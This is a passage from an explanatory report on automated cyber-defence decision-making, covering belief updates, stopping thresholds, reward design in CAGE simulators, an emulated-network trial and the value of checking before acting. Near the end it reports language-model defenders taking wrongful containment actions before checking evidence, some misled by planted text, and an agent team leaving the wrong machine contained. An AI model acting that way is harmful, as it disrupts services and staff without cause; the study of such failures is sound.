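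Since the defender can't see the state, its policy has to work from its belief. In a POMDP, the belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state. It summarises everything in the history of alerts and actions that matters for the next decision, so the defender doesn't need to store the history itself. After taking action u and observing z, the defender updates its belief b to

$$b'(i) = \frac{q(z \mid i)\,\sum_j P(i \mid j, u)\, b(j)}{\sum_m q(z \mid m)\,\sum_j P(m \mid j, u)\, b(j)}$$

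Here P(i | j, u) is the probability of moving from state j to state i, and q(z | i) is the probability of observing z in state i. The sum in the numerator is the probability of being in state i before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by q(z | i) gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an intrusion on the payroll server has a 1% chance of beginning in any 30-second step. The detector raises an alert in 60% of steps with an intruder present and in 10% of steps without one. The defender starts certain that the server is clean. After one alert, its belief in an intrusion is 6%. A second alert in the next step raises it to 30%, and a third to 73%. If the third step is quiet instead, the belief falls to 16%.

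These figures depend on each step's alert being independent evidence, so they are too high if the alerts share a harmless cause. An incorrect observation function is a separate problem.

#### Why one more look can be worth the risk

Waiting has a value that the one-shot threshold leaves out, because a quiet step may follow. In the earlier root attack example, the damage cost is 100, a fully effective response costs 40, and the threshold is 0.40. At a belief of 0.5, the defender would respond, because responding costs 40 and never responding has an expected cost of 50.

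Now suppose the defender can wait one step and respond only if another alert arrives. The delay lets a tenth of the damage happen. With the same detector, the expected cost has three parts:

- **The response:** another alert arrives with probability 0.35, which makes the expected response cost 14.
- **Damage during the delay:** with probability 0.3 an intruder is present and triggers the alert, having already done 10 units of damage. This adds 3.
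- **A missed attack:** with probability 0.2 an intruder is present but triggers no alert, and the full damage of 100 follows. This adds 20.

The total is 37, so the defender should wait a step even though its belief is above the one-shot threshold. Being able to look once more raises the threshold from 0.40 to about 0.55. If the delay let half the damage happen, looking again would not help and the threshold would stay at 0.40.

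The observation here requires only time, but a defender can also use other resources to get better evidence, for instance by scanning the machine.

### How complicated the best policy can become

A real defender can look again many times, on many machines. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) shows that this quickly complicates the best policy. Its example has only four machines. Two are targets, and each sits behind a middle machine that the attacker must take over first. A sensor on each machine reports it as good or bad, sometimes wrongly.

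The defender can do nothing, reset one of the middle machines or reset all four. Resetting a machine also shuts the attacker out of it for that step, so a reset that starts in time foils an attack launched from there. The payoffs are:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| A step with no target compromised | +10 |
| Resetting one middle machine | −30 |
| Resetting all machines | −50 |
| A target compromised, which ends the game | −800 |

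Booker and Musman chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily to create trade-offs between the actions. Needlessly resetting one middle machine cancels three steps of income, and losing a target cancels eighty.

In one version, each sensor reports a clean machine as bad 10% of the time. When every machine is clean, at least one of the four sensors therefore gives a false report in about 34% of steps. The attacker does nothing in 90% of steps, which makes waiting safer in any one step but leaves the defender with long stretches of ambiguous reports. If the defender thinks there is a 20% chance that the attacker holds a middle machine, waiting one more step has an expected loss of about 16 points (0.2 × 0.1 × 800), roughly half the points lost by a reset.

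Booker and Musman computed the optimal policy and drew it as a graph. Each node pairs a belief with the action to take, and each arrow leads from an observation to the next belief. A long chain of nodes covers the possibility that repeated false alarms are hiding a real compromise. In other versions of the same small problem, the optimal policy had more than 100,000 nodes and 300,000 arrows.

They think a person in a hurry probably couldn't make decisions this subtle, which is an argument for automation. The same subtlety makes the policy hard for a person to review before trusting it with a payroll server. The size of the optimal policy doesn't rule out a much smaller one that costs only slightly more.

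For larger networks, computing a complete policy in advance is impractical. Booker and Musman instead plan one action at a time while the incident unfolds. Their planner simulates a limited number of possible futures from the current belief, chooses the best next action, and repeats this after each observation. The result depends on how well the simulator represents the network and the attacker.

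The belief can also cover too many states to calculate exactly. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, model an industrial network in which three computers can control two water tanks. Each computer can be in any of five stages of compromise, and each tank can be working or corrupted. Combined with the attacker's latest action, these give several thousand possible states. The defender sees only counts of network packets, which normal operation also produces. It can keep watching, reset one computer or one tank's control process, or reset everything.

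Le and Stadler approximated the belief with a particle filter, which keeps a sample of possible states, moves each one forward according to the model, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest packet counts. They trained an agent on this approximate belief and tested it on an emulated system, a virtual copy running real software. The agent faced three types of attack and performed nearly as well as one that could see the true state.

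The model assumes that attacks and responses happen at the same time and take effect immediately, so it doesn't account for an attacker making another move during a slow reset. It also leaves out operational safety constraints, which could rule out some resets at an industrial plant no matter how strongly the defender believes an attack is underway.

### Waiting as a stopping problem

A simpler policy is possible if the defender has to decide only when to act. Statisticians call this an optimal stopping problem. At each step the decision maker either stops the process or makes another observation. Deciding when to sell an asset has the same form.

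In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) applied this idea to an organisation whose customers reach its servers through a public gateway. The defender's only action is to block the gateway, which ends any intrusion but also cuts off the customers. The defender gains 10 points for each step of service and loses 100 for each step under intrusion. Blocking earns 100 points if an intrusion is under way and loses 100 otherwise.

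The value of a belief b is the larger of what the defender gets by stopping and what it can expect by continuing:

$$V(b) = \max\Big\{R_{\text{stop}}(b),\; R_{\text{continue}}(b) + \sum_{o} P(o \mid b)\,V(b_o)\Big\}$$

The last term, which a one-shot comparison lacks, is the value of the next decision averaged over the possible observations o, each of which leads to a new belief b_o.

Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy is to block the gateway if and only if the belief in an intrusion is at least some threshold α\*. In their proof, the expected reward from blocking is a straight line in the belief, while the best expected reward from continuing is a convex curve, which bends upward. The line can lie on or above such a curve only over one unbroken range of beliefs. Blocking is best when an intrusion is certain, so this range runs from α\* to 1. In a small example that they solved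 exactly, α\* was about 0.36.

The trained agent received running totals of alerts and login attempts rather than a belief about whether an intrusion had begun. It learned to block the gateway with high probability once the number of alerts passed about 130. In 80% of the episodes, a rule that blocked at the first alert acted before any intrusion had begun.

#### Several actions in a fixed order

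Blocking all customers is drastic, so Hammar and Stadler extended the model in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) to several actions, which the defender takes in a fixed order. In their test, the defender first revoked user certificates, which recovers compromised accounts. It then blocked internet addresses that the detector had flagged, and finally blocked the gateway, which was the only action that ended the episode.

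Each action has its own threshold, and a more severe action never has a lower threshold than a milder one. A moderate belief that an intrusion is under way may justify revoking certificates but not cutting off every customer. The one-shot formula in the payroll example gave a similar order, with a lower threshold for ending a session than for powering off the server. But here the defender can also take a mild action and then keep watching.

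The payoffs explain why the last threshold is high. Service earns 1 point per step, and an intrusion begins after 100 steps on average. Blocking the gateway during an intrusion earns 12.5 points, but blocking it on a false alarm early in an episode gives up around 100 points of future service. If the defender counted only the current step, blocking would look better than waiting once it believed the chance of an intrusion was only about 6%, because blocking would give up just one point of service.

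The model exaggerates this loss in one respect, because its blocked gateway never reopens. A real operator could restore service after finding that the alarm was false. Kreidl's model includes this return to normal, but its cycle then depends on how soon the next attack comes.

#### What the theorem assumes

For a single action, the threshold result needs no special assumption about alerts. For several actions, Hammar and Stadler assume that alerts have a property called total positivity of order 2, or TP2. In practical terms, the more alerts there are, the stronger the evidence of an intrusion must be. If x and y are two alert counts and y is larger, then

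$$f(y \mid \text{intrusion})\, f(x \mid \text{none}) \;\ge\; f(x \mid \text{intrusion})\, f(y \mid \text{none})$$

where f is the probability of each count. An intruder who switches off logging could break this assumption, because complete silence would then be more suspicious than a few routine alerts. So could a monthly payroll run that produces more alerts than any attack.

Hammar and Stadler checked the TP2 assumption on alert data in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023). They measured alerts over 23,000 steps and fitted smooth distributions to the counts with and without an intrusion. Almost all of about 72 million comparisons like the one above satisfied the inequality. TP2 is therefore a reasonable approximation on their network, although the theorem requires every comparison to satisfy the inequality.

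The two 2021 models also assume that an intrusion is equally likely to begin at every step, and that the attacker then follows a fixed sequence of actions. The 2023 version lets the attacker choose when to start and stop, but the defender's best response to any given attacker still has thresholds. Analyzing how such an attacker exploits those thresholds requires game theory.

### Results on an emulated network

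Hammar (2024) writes in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* that earlier response systems with proofs of optimality had been validated only on paper or in simulation. Hammar and Stadler instead tested their policies on an emulated network of 31 components, including web servers, databases and a gateway. Simulated customers used the services while an automated attacker scanned the network, guessed passwords and exploited known vulnerabilities.

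The policies were trained in a faster, simplified simulation that drew its alerts from measurements on the emulated network. Hammar (2026) explains in *CSLE* that simulation is more practical for training because learning takes thousands of attempts, and an attack or configuration change can take several minutes on the emulated network but only milliseconds in simulation. Practising on the live network would also disrupt its services.

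The theorem reduces the policy to a few thresholds, so the learning program only has to find those numbers. It shifts each threshold slightly in a random direction and runs an episode, then runs another with the opposite shifts. It then moves the thresholds toward whichever version received the higher reward. In the three-action experiments, this was considerably faster than a general learning method that had to train a neural network.

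The experiments used three attackers. The novice tried many passwords and scanned noisily, and revoking certificates was enough to stop it. The experienced attacker was quieter, and stopping it took two actions. The expert avoided password guessing, and only the third action, blocking the gateway, stopped it.

Against all three attackers, the learned policies prevented nearly every intrusion and seldom acted before one had begun. Their total reward came close to that of an ideal defender that knew exactly when the intrusion started. They did slightly worse on the emulated network than in simulation. They acted too early more often against the two quieter attackers, whose alerts looked much like those from ordinary use.

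The evidence has limits. Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy for each attacker and tested it against the same one, so each policy had the right number of actions for its opponent. Each evaluation used 500 episodes in simulation but only five on the emulated network. The learned policies also beat the Snort detector, but to fit Snort into their model, the researchers counted every 100 packets it dropped as one defensive action. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how Snort would perform in normal use.

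The 2023 experiments used seven actions, including four new ones that dropped traffic linked to alerts of different priorities. Under the learned policy, an intrusion lasted two steps on average, or about a minute, compared with three steps under the rule based on Snort. A rule that acted on any alert brought the average close to zero, because it had usually taken all seven actions before an intrusion began, but it also blocked nearly all the customers' traffic. The learned policy blocked slightly more customer traffic than the Snort rule, but also more of the attacker's traffic.

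In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the order of actions, so the agent learned only when to take the next one. Even if every alert pointed to the payroll server, the agent could not skip the earlier steps and isolate that machine.

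## The case for training an agent on both costs, and a test on a working network

An agent that could take any action on any machine would have far more choices to weigh than Hammar and Stadler's agents, and no theorem reduces those choices to a few thresholds. Designers usually put both costs into such an agent's reward and let it learn when an interruption is justified.

### Why train a policy instead of calculating it

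Exact calculation becomes impractical on quite small networks, as Booker and Musman's four-machine example showed. CAGE-2, a widely used simulator, has 13 machines and 145 possible defensive actions. Its agent receives four bits of information about each machine, which allows for 2^52 (about 4.5 quadrillion) different observations, although many never occur.

Real networks are larger still. A single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of data, according to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 25 specialists. Users and attackers also change their behaviour over time.

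Training also means the designer doesn't have to specify the probabilities used in Kreidl's formulas, because the agent learns from what happens in the simulator. Hicks and colleagues consider this a particular strength, because attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when they designed a system. But the simulator still contains assumptions, because its builders have to decide how attackers and employees behave.

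The agent maximises its total reward over a whole episode (one run of the simulation), so it can learn about delayed effects that a one-shot comparison leaves out. It might learn that checking a machine now avoids wiping it later, or that a certain kind of alert is usually a false alarm. An agent can therefore learn restraint, provided that the simulator includes false alarms and deducts points for acting on them.

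Companies already use fixed playbooks to automatically isolate or reinstall a machine when a known pattern appears. But in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning, the term for this kind of training.

### The charge for restoring a machine in CAGE-2

CAGE-2 was the second in a series of public competitions for automated defenders. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes its simulated network, which supports a factory. One section contains employees' machines, another contains the servers that support them, and a third contains the operational server that the factory depends on. The attacker starts each episode in control of one employee's machine, and the defender can't remove the attacker from that machine.

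At each step the defender takes one action. It can do nothing, monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, or set up a decoy, which is a fake service that wastes the attacker's time. It can also remove the attacker from a machine, which works only if the attacker hasn't gained root access, or restore the machine to a clean state, which works even then. The reward at each step is

$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - u - 10\,m$$

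Here h is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has root access, and s is the number of servers on which the attacker has it. The value of u is 1 if the defender restores a machine and 0 otherwise, and m is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the defender can do nothing about the machine where the attacker starts. The best possible score is zero.

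The reward deducts one point for restoring a machine, whichever machine it is and whether or not an attacker was on it. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), which uses the same reward, says this deduction simulates the harm that disruptions do in a working system. In the earlier cost model, it is a response cost r of 1 with no separate disruption penalty k.

Restoring an employee's machine therefore prevents more loss than it causes if the attacker would otherwise have kept it for more than ten steps. For a server, the threshold is one step. The benefit of restoring an employee's machine can be larger than this suggests, because the attacker reaches the servers through the employees' machines. An agent has to learn this from experience.

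#### What the competitors' agents learned

Teams submitted 18 agents, and the organisers could evaluate 16 of them. They ran each agent for 1,000 episodes with each combination of three attackers and three episode lengths. One attacker heads straight for the operational server, another explores the network section by section, and the third does nothing.

Almost all the agents scored a perfect zero against the inactive attacker, which means they never restored a machine. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from its reward to leave a quiet network alone. It is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave on a busy network, because Kiely and colleagues mention no simulated employees whose work could set off alerts. Hicks and colleagues warn that without simulated users, an agent may learn to stop attackers in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

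Training also helped against the active attackers. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) gives the organisers' results for a simple rule that restores machines when it detects an intruder. Over 100 steps against the direct attacker, the rule lost 184 points, while the best submitted agent lost between 11 and 12. The penalty for restoring machines is at most 100 points over 100 steps, so at least 84 of the rule's lost points came from damage it failed to prevent.

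The best agents avoided restoring machines partly by using other actions instead. Two of the top three relied on decoys, and the other analysed machines and removed the attacker before it gained root access. The CAGE-2 reward has no penalty for decoys or removals. On a real server, killing the wrong process can interrupt somebody's work, so some of the agents' apparent restraint comes from the designers leaving that disruption out of the reward.

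### How the reward changes a defender's behaviour

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) offer evidence on whether penalizing an agent for restoring makes it restore less. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, they compared the standard CAGE-2 reward with several simpler ones. One gives a point for each step in which the network is uncompromised and the attacker is still confined to the employees' section, with no penalty for restoring. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it depends on only a few situations.

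They trained 25 agents on each reward against the direct attacker, then ran the finished agents for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The averages per episode were:

| | Standard reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restores of employees' machines | 16.3 | 62.9 |
| Restores of supporting servers | 57.4 | 3.0 |
| Restores of the operational server | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| All restores | 85.6 | 66.3 |
| Disruptions of the operational server by the attacker | 0.03 | 0.28 |

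The agents that were penalized for restoring machines did so more often, mostly on servers. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the relative sizes of the penalties in the standard reward. The penalty for a compromised employee machine is so small that restoring it seems not worthwhile, so the agent neglects the machines through which the attacker advances and then has to keep restoring servers.

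This can't be the whole explanation. Against the same attacker and with the same reward, the best competition entry lost fewer than 12 points over 100 steps, so it can't have averaged more than about a dozen restores per episode. An agent can therefore score well under the standard reward while restoring much less often than these agents did. Bates and colleagues used a training program's default settings, and their result suggests that the standard reward is hard to learn from, not that it favours constant restoring.

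The sparse reward also had a drawback. Agents trained on it were better at keeping the attacker off the servers, but when they failed, which was rare, the attacker was more likely to disrupt the operational server. When scored on the standard reward, they did slightly better than the other agents in the median case but worse on average.

A sparse reward doesn't reliably produce restraint either. Bates and colleagues repeated the comparison in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, with an attacker that had a 90% chance of attacking at each step and whose attacks always succeeded. When the attacker moved first in each step, agents with the sparse reward restored a machine at every one of the 100 steps, while agents penalized half a point per restore restored one 81 times. When the defender moved first and could place decoys, the sparse-reward agents restored less than once per episode and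 placed decoys almost all the time.

The main score in these experiments counts compromised machines and ignores lost service. An agent that wiped a machine at every step could therefore get the best possible score in Yawning Titan when the attacker moved first, even though the same behaviour on a payroll server would stop staff from being paid.

#### Putting a price on waiting

Some designers also assign points to waiting. Yawning Titan's original reward gives the defender half a point for doing nothing, while one version that Bates and colleagues built deducts a tenth of a point.

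Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to make a defender "more proactive". The original reward deducted 20 points for placing a decoy and none for doing nothing. One of the new versions awarded 20 points for placing a decoy and deducted 5 for doing nothing. This shifted the immediate reward by 45 points in favour of placing a decoy, although decoys had not become more effective or attacks more likely. How often an agent waits therefore depends on its designers' preferences as well as on the evidence it receives.

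*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model more cautiously. During training, the agent earns a bonus of at most 0.01 when it follows the model's advice about a newly compromised machine, and the finished agent runs without the model. On CAGE-2, its average final score against the direct attacker was −17.9, compared with −21.5 for an agent trained without the bonus. But the model could recommend only analysing a machine, removing the attacker or restoring the machine, never waiting. The bonuses could therefore help the agent learn good responses faster, but they never directly encouraged restraint.

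#### Costs missing from the reward

An agent has no reason to protect something that doesn't affect its reward. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues added a login server, a database server and a web server to CAGE-2 but left them out of the reward. The trained agent protected the operational server but did not defend the three new ones.

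Adding a bonus for protecting these servers worked on a network of 16 machines, where the agent chose a suitable action in about 91% of steps. On the largest networks, with up to 61 machines, the bonus had almost no effect. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare a signal among so many possible states and actions.

Their alternative leaves the trained policy alone and mixes in a second one that favours protecting the chosen servers:

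$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1 - \alpha)\,\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{protect}}(a \mid o)$$

Each π gives the probability of taking action a after observation o, and α sets the weight of the second policy. An operator could raise α in the week when salaries are due, without retraining the agent. This method remained effective at every network size, although a higher α reduced the original reward. A variant that switched to the protective policy only after detecting a compromise avoided a constant loss of reward, but it always reacted at least one step late.

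#### When the charge distorts the score

CAGE-4, a later challenge in which several agents defend a larger network together, also deducts one point for every restore, though the reward tables in its documentation don't list this penalty. Rice and colleagues found that the penalty accounted for 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison. It also accounted for about 40 of the 51 points separating KEEP from the other, H-MARL.

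A restore in CAGE-4 takes five steps, and the simulator discards any command sent to an agent that is still busy. The simulator deducts points for a restore even when it discards the command. H-MARL normally waits until an agent is free before sending it a command. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, H-MARL's score fell by 146 points per episode, although it carried out exactly the same actions on the network at every step and so caused no extra disruption.

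Chance also affects the scores. Two copies of the same policy, run on the same 100 starting conditions, differed by up to 14.9 points, more than three times the gap between first and second place in the competition. Hicks and colleagues recommend keeping rewards simple, justifying each part of them, and examining what an agent does as well as the points it collects.

### Two-hour attacks on 37 machines

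All these results come from simulators. Nyberg and colleagues also trained their agents in simulation, but tested them on the Swedish network of 37 virtual machines. They ran 134 attacks of two hours each, about the time the attack software needed to reach its goals when nobody interfered. Before each attack, they restored the network to the same saved state and let it settle for half an hour.

The attacker had two settings. In the guided setting, it ignored machines that weren't on the fastest route to the payroll server. In the exploratory setting, it chose its targets more randomly and had more techniques available. The simulated employees were at work in some episodes and absent in others. The researchers also sometimes removed a few machines to see whether the agents could cope with a changed network.

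They compared five kinds of defender:

- **Doing nothing:** a baseline that lets the attack run its course.
- **Heuristic:** a handwritten rule that responds on a machine whenever the state estimate shows an attack step there.
- **Trained agent:** an agent that learned in a simulator where every reported attack step was real.
- **Agent trained with noise:** the same design, but the simulator falsely reported 1% of attack steps and missed 1% of real ones.
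- **People:** five volunteers with experience of analysing logs, who used the monitoring dashboard and a web form with the same two commands as the agents.

Both trained agents represent the network as a graph of machines, accounts and connections, and identify each item by its type rather than its name, so they can handle added or missing machines without retraining. Removing machines did not significantly change any agent's results, but only three machines could be removed, and none was on the guided attacker's route.

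#### What the defender pays for

The cost function uses ratings from 1 to 5 for each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability. These came from the outside party that designed the network's functions. If C, I and A are the three ratings, the cost of one 30-second step is

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{taken over}} (C + I) + \sum_{\text{powered off}} A + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{blocked}} A$$

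The ratings imply an action threshold for each machine. A takeover of the payroll server costs 7 points per step, and powering the server off costs 5. If powering it off would prevent a lasting takeover, the defender should do so when the probability of that takeover is above 5/7, or about 0.71. The same calculation for other machines gives:

| Machine | Cost of a takeover (C + I) | Cost of powering off (A) | Threshold for powering off | Threshold for blocking |
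|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll server | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Employee's computer | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Mail server | 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| File server | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

These thresholds assume that the response works fully and that the attacker wouldn't have spread to other machines. The thresholds would be lower if the attacker would have spread. For the file server, powering off is worthwhile only to protect the rest of the network.

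An employee's computer has the same ratings as the payroll server, so shutting down one person's machine counts as much as stopping everyone's pay. The network has 16 of these computers, so overreacting to employees' activity carries a very large penalty. Whether attack damage and lost service belong on one scale is a separate question.

The defenders had no command to switch a machine back on or unblock it, so the penalty for each response continued until the episode ended. With about 240 steps in two hours, a defender that needlessly powered off one employee's computer at the start would lose around 1,200 points. An operator who could reverse the mistake after ten minutes would lose about 100. The penalty also began as soon as the defender sent a command, even if the command never ran.

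#### The results

The table gives the average return with simulated employees present. Returns are negative because they add up costs, so a value closer to zero is better.

| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Heuristic | −9,525 | −12,157 |
| Trained agent | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Agent trained with noise | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| People | −2,956 | −2,875 |

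The agent trained with noise did better than the heuristic in both settings, and the agent trained without noise did worse. Against the guided attacker, no defender, human or automated, did better on average than doing nothing.

Nyberg and colleagues also report attack costs and defence costs separately. Subtracting a defender's attack cost from the cost of doing nothing gives the damage it prevented, which can then be set against the disruption it caused:

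| Defender | Guided: damage prevented | Guided: disruption caused | Exploratory: damage prevented | Exploratory: disruption caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 1,404 | 8,046 | 8,825 | 10,107 |
| Trained agent | 1,448 | 11,770 | 9,060 | 12,456 |
| Agent trained with noise | 1,228 | 4,157 | 7,843 | 5,565 |
| People | 742 | 815 | 9,069 | 1,069 |

The guided attacker took over few valuable machines, so there was little damage to prevent. The trained agent prevented about half of it, but caused eight points of disruption for every point of damage it prevented. The exploratory attacker did almost four times as much damage when nobody interfered, so there was more for a defender to prevent. Even so, only the people and the agent trained with noise prevented more damage than they caused in disruption.

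#### Why the trained agent overreacted

The agent trained without noise caused more disruption than the handwritten heuristic, partly because its training included no false reports and so did not discourage it from acting on every report. It could also respond on machines connected to the one with the alert, whereas the heuristic acted only on the machine directly affected.

The live network produced many more false reports than either agent's training had included. While employees were working, the rate was 3.3% per attack step, compared with 1% in the training that included noise.

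The agent trained with just 1% noise waited 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the agent trained without noise and 88% for the heuristic. It therefore acted less than half as often as the other trained agent.

The false alert rate was high partly because of how Nyberg and colleagues chose to translate alerts into attack steps. They studied a week of alerts triggered by the attacker, the simulated employees and ordinary system services. They preferred catching every attack step to avoiding false reports, so they linked most of these alerts to some attack step, regardless of the cause. Improving the translation might help the agents as much as better training would.

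Against the guided attacker, the presence of employees raised the costs of the agent trained with noise by 80% and roughly doubled those of the heuristic and the other trained agent. Against the exploratory attacker, costs rose only 5% to 14%. That attacker scanned the employees' computers and set off alerts there even when the employees were absent, so the agents were already responding to alerts in that part of the network.

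False alarms also seem to have weakened the defence. Against the guided attacker, the attack cost for the agent trained without noise rose from 816 to 1,435 when employees were present. The researchers suggest that the attacker gained time while the agent dealt with false alarms, since the agent could take only one action per step.

Because it was cautious, the agent trained with noise sometimes let the exploratory attacker reach the employees' computers. Its results therefore varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745 around the average of −8,597. Each automated defender ran in about 30 episodes, divided among four conditions (two attackers, each with and without employees). Each average is therefore based on perhaps seven or eight episodes, which would give this one a standard error of about 1,700 points. The agent's lead of 2,278 points over doing nothing is encouraging, but it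 could be due to chance.

#### Changing the balance between the two costs

The ranking depends on the weight given to attack damage relative to lost service, so Nyberg and colleagues recalculated the returns for a range of weights. Their formula and their text disagree about which end of the scale stands for which cost, but the results can be stated without the scale. Doing nothing is always best if only lost service matters, because both commands reduce availability. If only attack damage matters, the agent trained without noise is best in most settings.

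Between these extremes, they estimate that attack damage would need roughly 30% more weight for any agent to beat doing nothing against the guided attacker. Against the exploratory attacker, a trained agent would still beat doing nothing if damage had 30% less weight.

In the guided setting, the agents' average results are worse with employees present. The agent trained with noise caused 4,157 points of disruption to prevent 1,228 points of damage, so damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much as disruption for the agent to break even. Without employees, the factor is about 1.25, which is close to the researchers' estimate. An organisation choosing these weights would need to know how many false alerts its own employees cause, as well as how much it values its data.

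#### What the people did differently

Three of the volunteers faced the guided attacker and scored −2,372, −2,999 and −3,497. Only the first did better than the average for doing nothing. The two who faced the exploratory attacker scored −3,133 and −2,617. Five people are too few to show how well human operators perform in general, but all five disrupted the network far less than the automated defenders did on average.

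The volunteers were no better than the agent trained with noise at stopping the guided attacker. Their average attack cost was 2,141, compared with the agent's 1,655. Their advantage came from ignoring false alerts, and they caused about a fifth as much disruption.

They may have had better information as well as better judgement. The dashboard let them look at the monitoring system's own alerts, while the agents received only the attack steps that the software had translated those alerts into. A person might see that a remote command looked like routine maintenance, but an agent would have only a record of a suspected attack. The experiment can't separate the effect of better information from that of better judgement.

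#### How far the results carry

Early in the test, a fault kept the attack software from working properly for several rounds, and the researchers thought their agents were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the agents with a defender that did nothing. After that, they started each day with an undefended attack to check that the software worked.

The test may also understate the cost of false alarms, because every scored episode contained an attack, while most two-hour periods on a real network don't. Without an attack, doing nothing costs zero and every shutdown is a loss, so an agent that overreacts to employees' activity would compare even less favourably with waiting.

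The results come from one network and one attack program. The training simulator also differed from the network in ways the researchers hadn't intended. In the simulator, a defender could shut the attacker out completely, but on the network the attacker always kept the unmonitored machine it started from. One kind of attack step, a connection to another part of the network, never appeared in the agents' state estimate.

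Nyberg and colleagues consider their agents far from ready for a real organisation, mainly because they are so sensitive to false alerts. An obvious next experiment is to train an agent at the 3.3% false alert rate they measured. If that agent still caused much more disruption than the volunteers, the mismatch in false alert rates could not be the main cause.

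## The case for holding disruptive actions until evidence or a person confirms them

On the Swedish network, human volunteers caused far less disruption than the trained agents. One response is to make the defender investigate or ask a person by default before it takes service away from anyone. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian commentary on AI investigators, Antipov (2026) argues that software may investigate on its own within preset limits, but that its right to block systems or lock out employees needs stricter limits, because a model's confidence is no substitute for evidence.

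Language models working unsupervised have often acted before checking the evidence. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models, since superseded, on 40 simulated incidents each. The attacker sent a phishing e-mail, stole passwords and then moved towards the data, and some of the evidence contained text planted to mislead the defender. The models could read logs and e-mails, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. They wrongly contained something in 45% to 82.5% of the incidents, and only 37.5% to 54.2% of their containment actions came after they had checked trusted evidence about the target. When they acted, they found the real threat but often acted against other targets as well.

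Waiting longer did little to prevent wrongful actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took its first containment action at step 10.6 of 15 on average, compared with step 4.1 for GPT-5.2. Sonnet had the lowest share of incidents with a wrongful action, 45%, but it also contained nothing in 37.5% of incidents. When it did act, 72% of incidents included a wrongful action, not far below GPT-5.2's 82.5%. A delay helps only if the defender learns something during it that could change the decision.

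### What a check is worth

The value of information is the fall in expected cost obtained by observing something before deciding. Howard gave the idea its standard form in 1966. For a check with possible results o, it is

$$\text{VOI} = \min_a E[C(a)] - \Big(c + \sum_o P(o)\,\min_a E[C'(a)\mid o]\Big)$$

Here C(a) is the cost of taking action a now, and C′(a) is the cost of taking it after the check, including any damage done in the meantime. The effort of the check is c. The check is worth making if the result is positive.

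In the earlier example of the remote command on the payroll server, the damage cost was 100, and powering the server off had a response cost of 40 and a disruption penalty of 60. If the defender estimates a 70% chance of an intruder, powering off at once has an expected cost of 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58, while never responding has an expected cost of 70. Without a check, the defender should therefore power the server off. But in two minutes it could find out whether an administrator had scheduled maintenance. Assume for now that this would settle whether there is an intruder, and that the only drawback of checking is the delay.

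| | Slow intruder (5% of the damage in two minutes) | Fast intruder (50% of the damage in two minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power off at once | 58 | 58 |
| Check, then power off only if there is an intruder | 0.7 × (5 + 40) = 31.5 | 0.7 × (50 + 40) = 63 |
| Value of the check | 26.5 | −5 |

The check nearly halves the expected cost against the slow intruder but raises it against the fast one. It breaks even when about 43% of the damage happens during the two minutes.

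Whether to check first depends on how likely the defender thinks an intrusion is, as well as on the intruder's speed. If the check also takes one unit of staff time, it is worth making against the slow intruder when that probability is between about 2% and 94%, but against the fast intruder only when it is between 10% and 66%. Checking first is therefore a sound default for almost any alert when attacks are slow, but when they are fast it is sound only if the defender is in real doubt.

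An imperfect check can still be useful. If this one gave the wrong answer one time in ten, in either direction, its value against the slow intruder would fall from 26.5 to about 20. But even an accurate check has no value if its result can't change the action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an exercise in which language-model agents handled an incident together. The agent in the analyst's role worked out from its own records that the compromised machine was vpn-gw-2 and objected that the team had contained vpn-gw-1. The agent acting as team lead replied that it couldn't authorise a change of target and asked for the disagreement to be recorded, which left the wrong machine contained.

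### How often checking comes out best

Mohammadi Ruzbahani used a simulated chemical plant to measure how often checking first is better than acting immediately. The plant is a version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in industrial control, with a simulated control network added.

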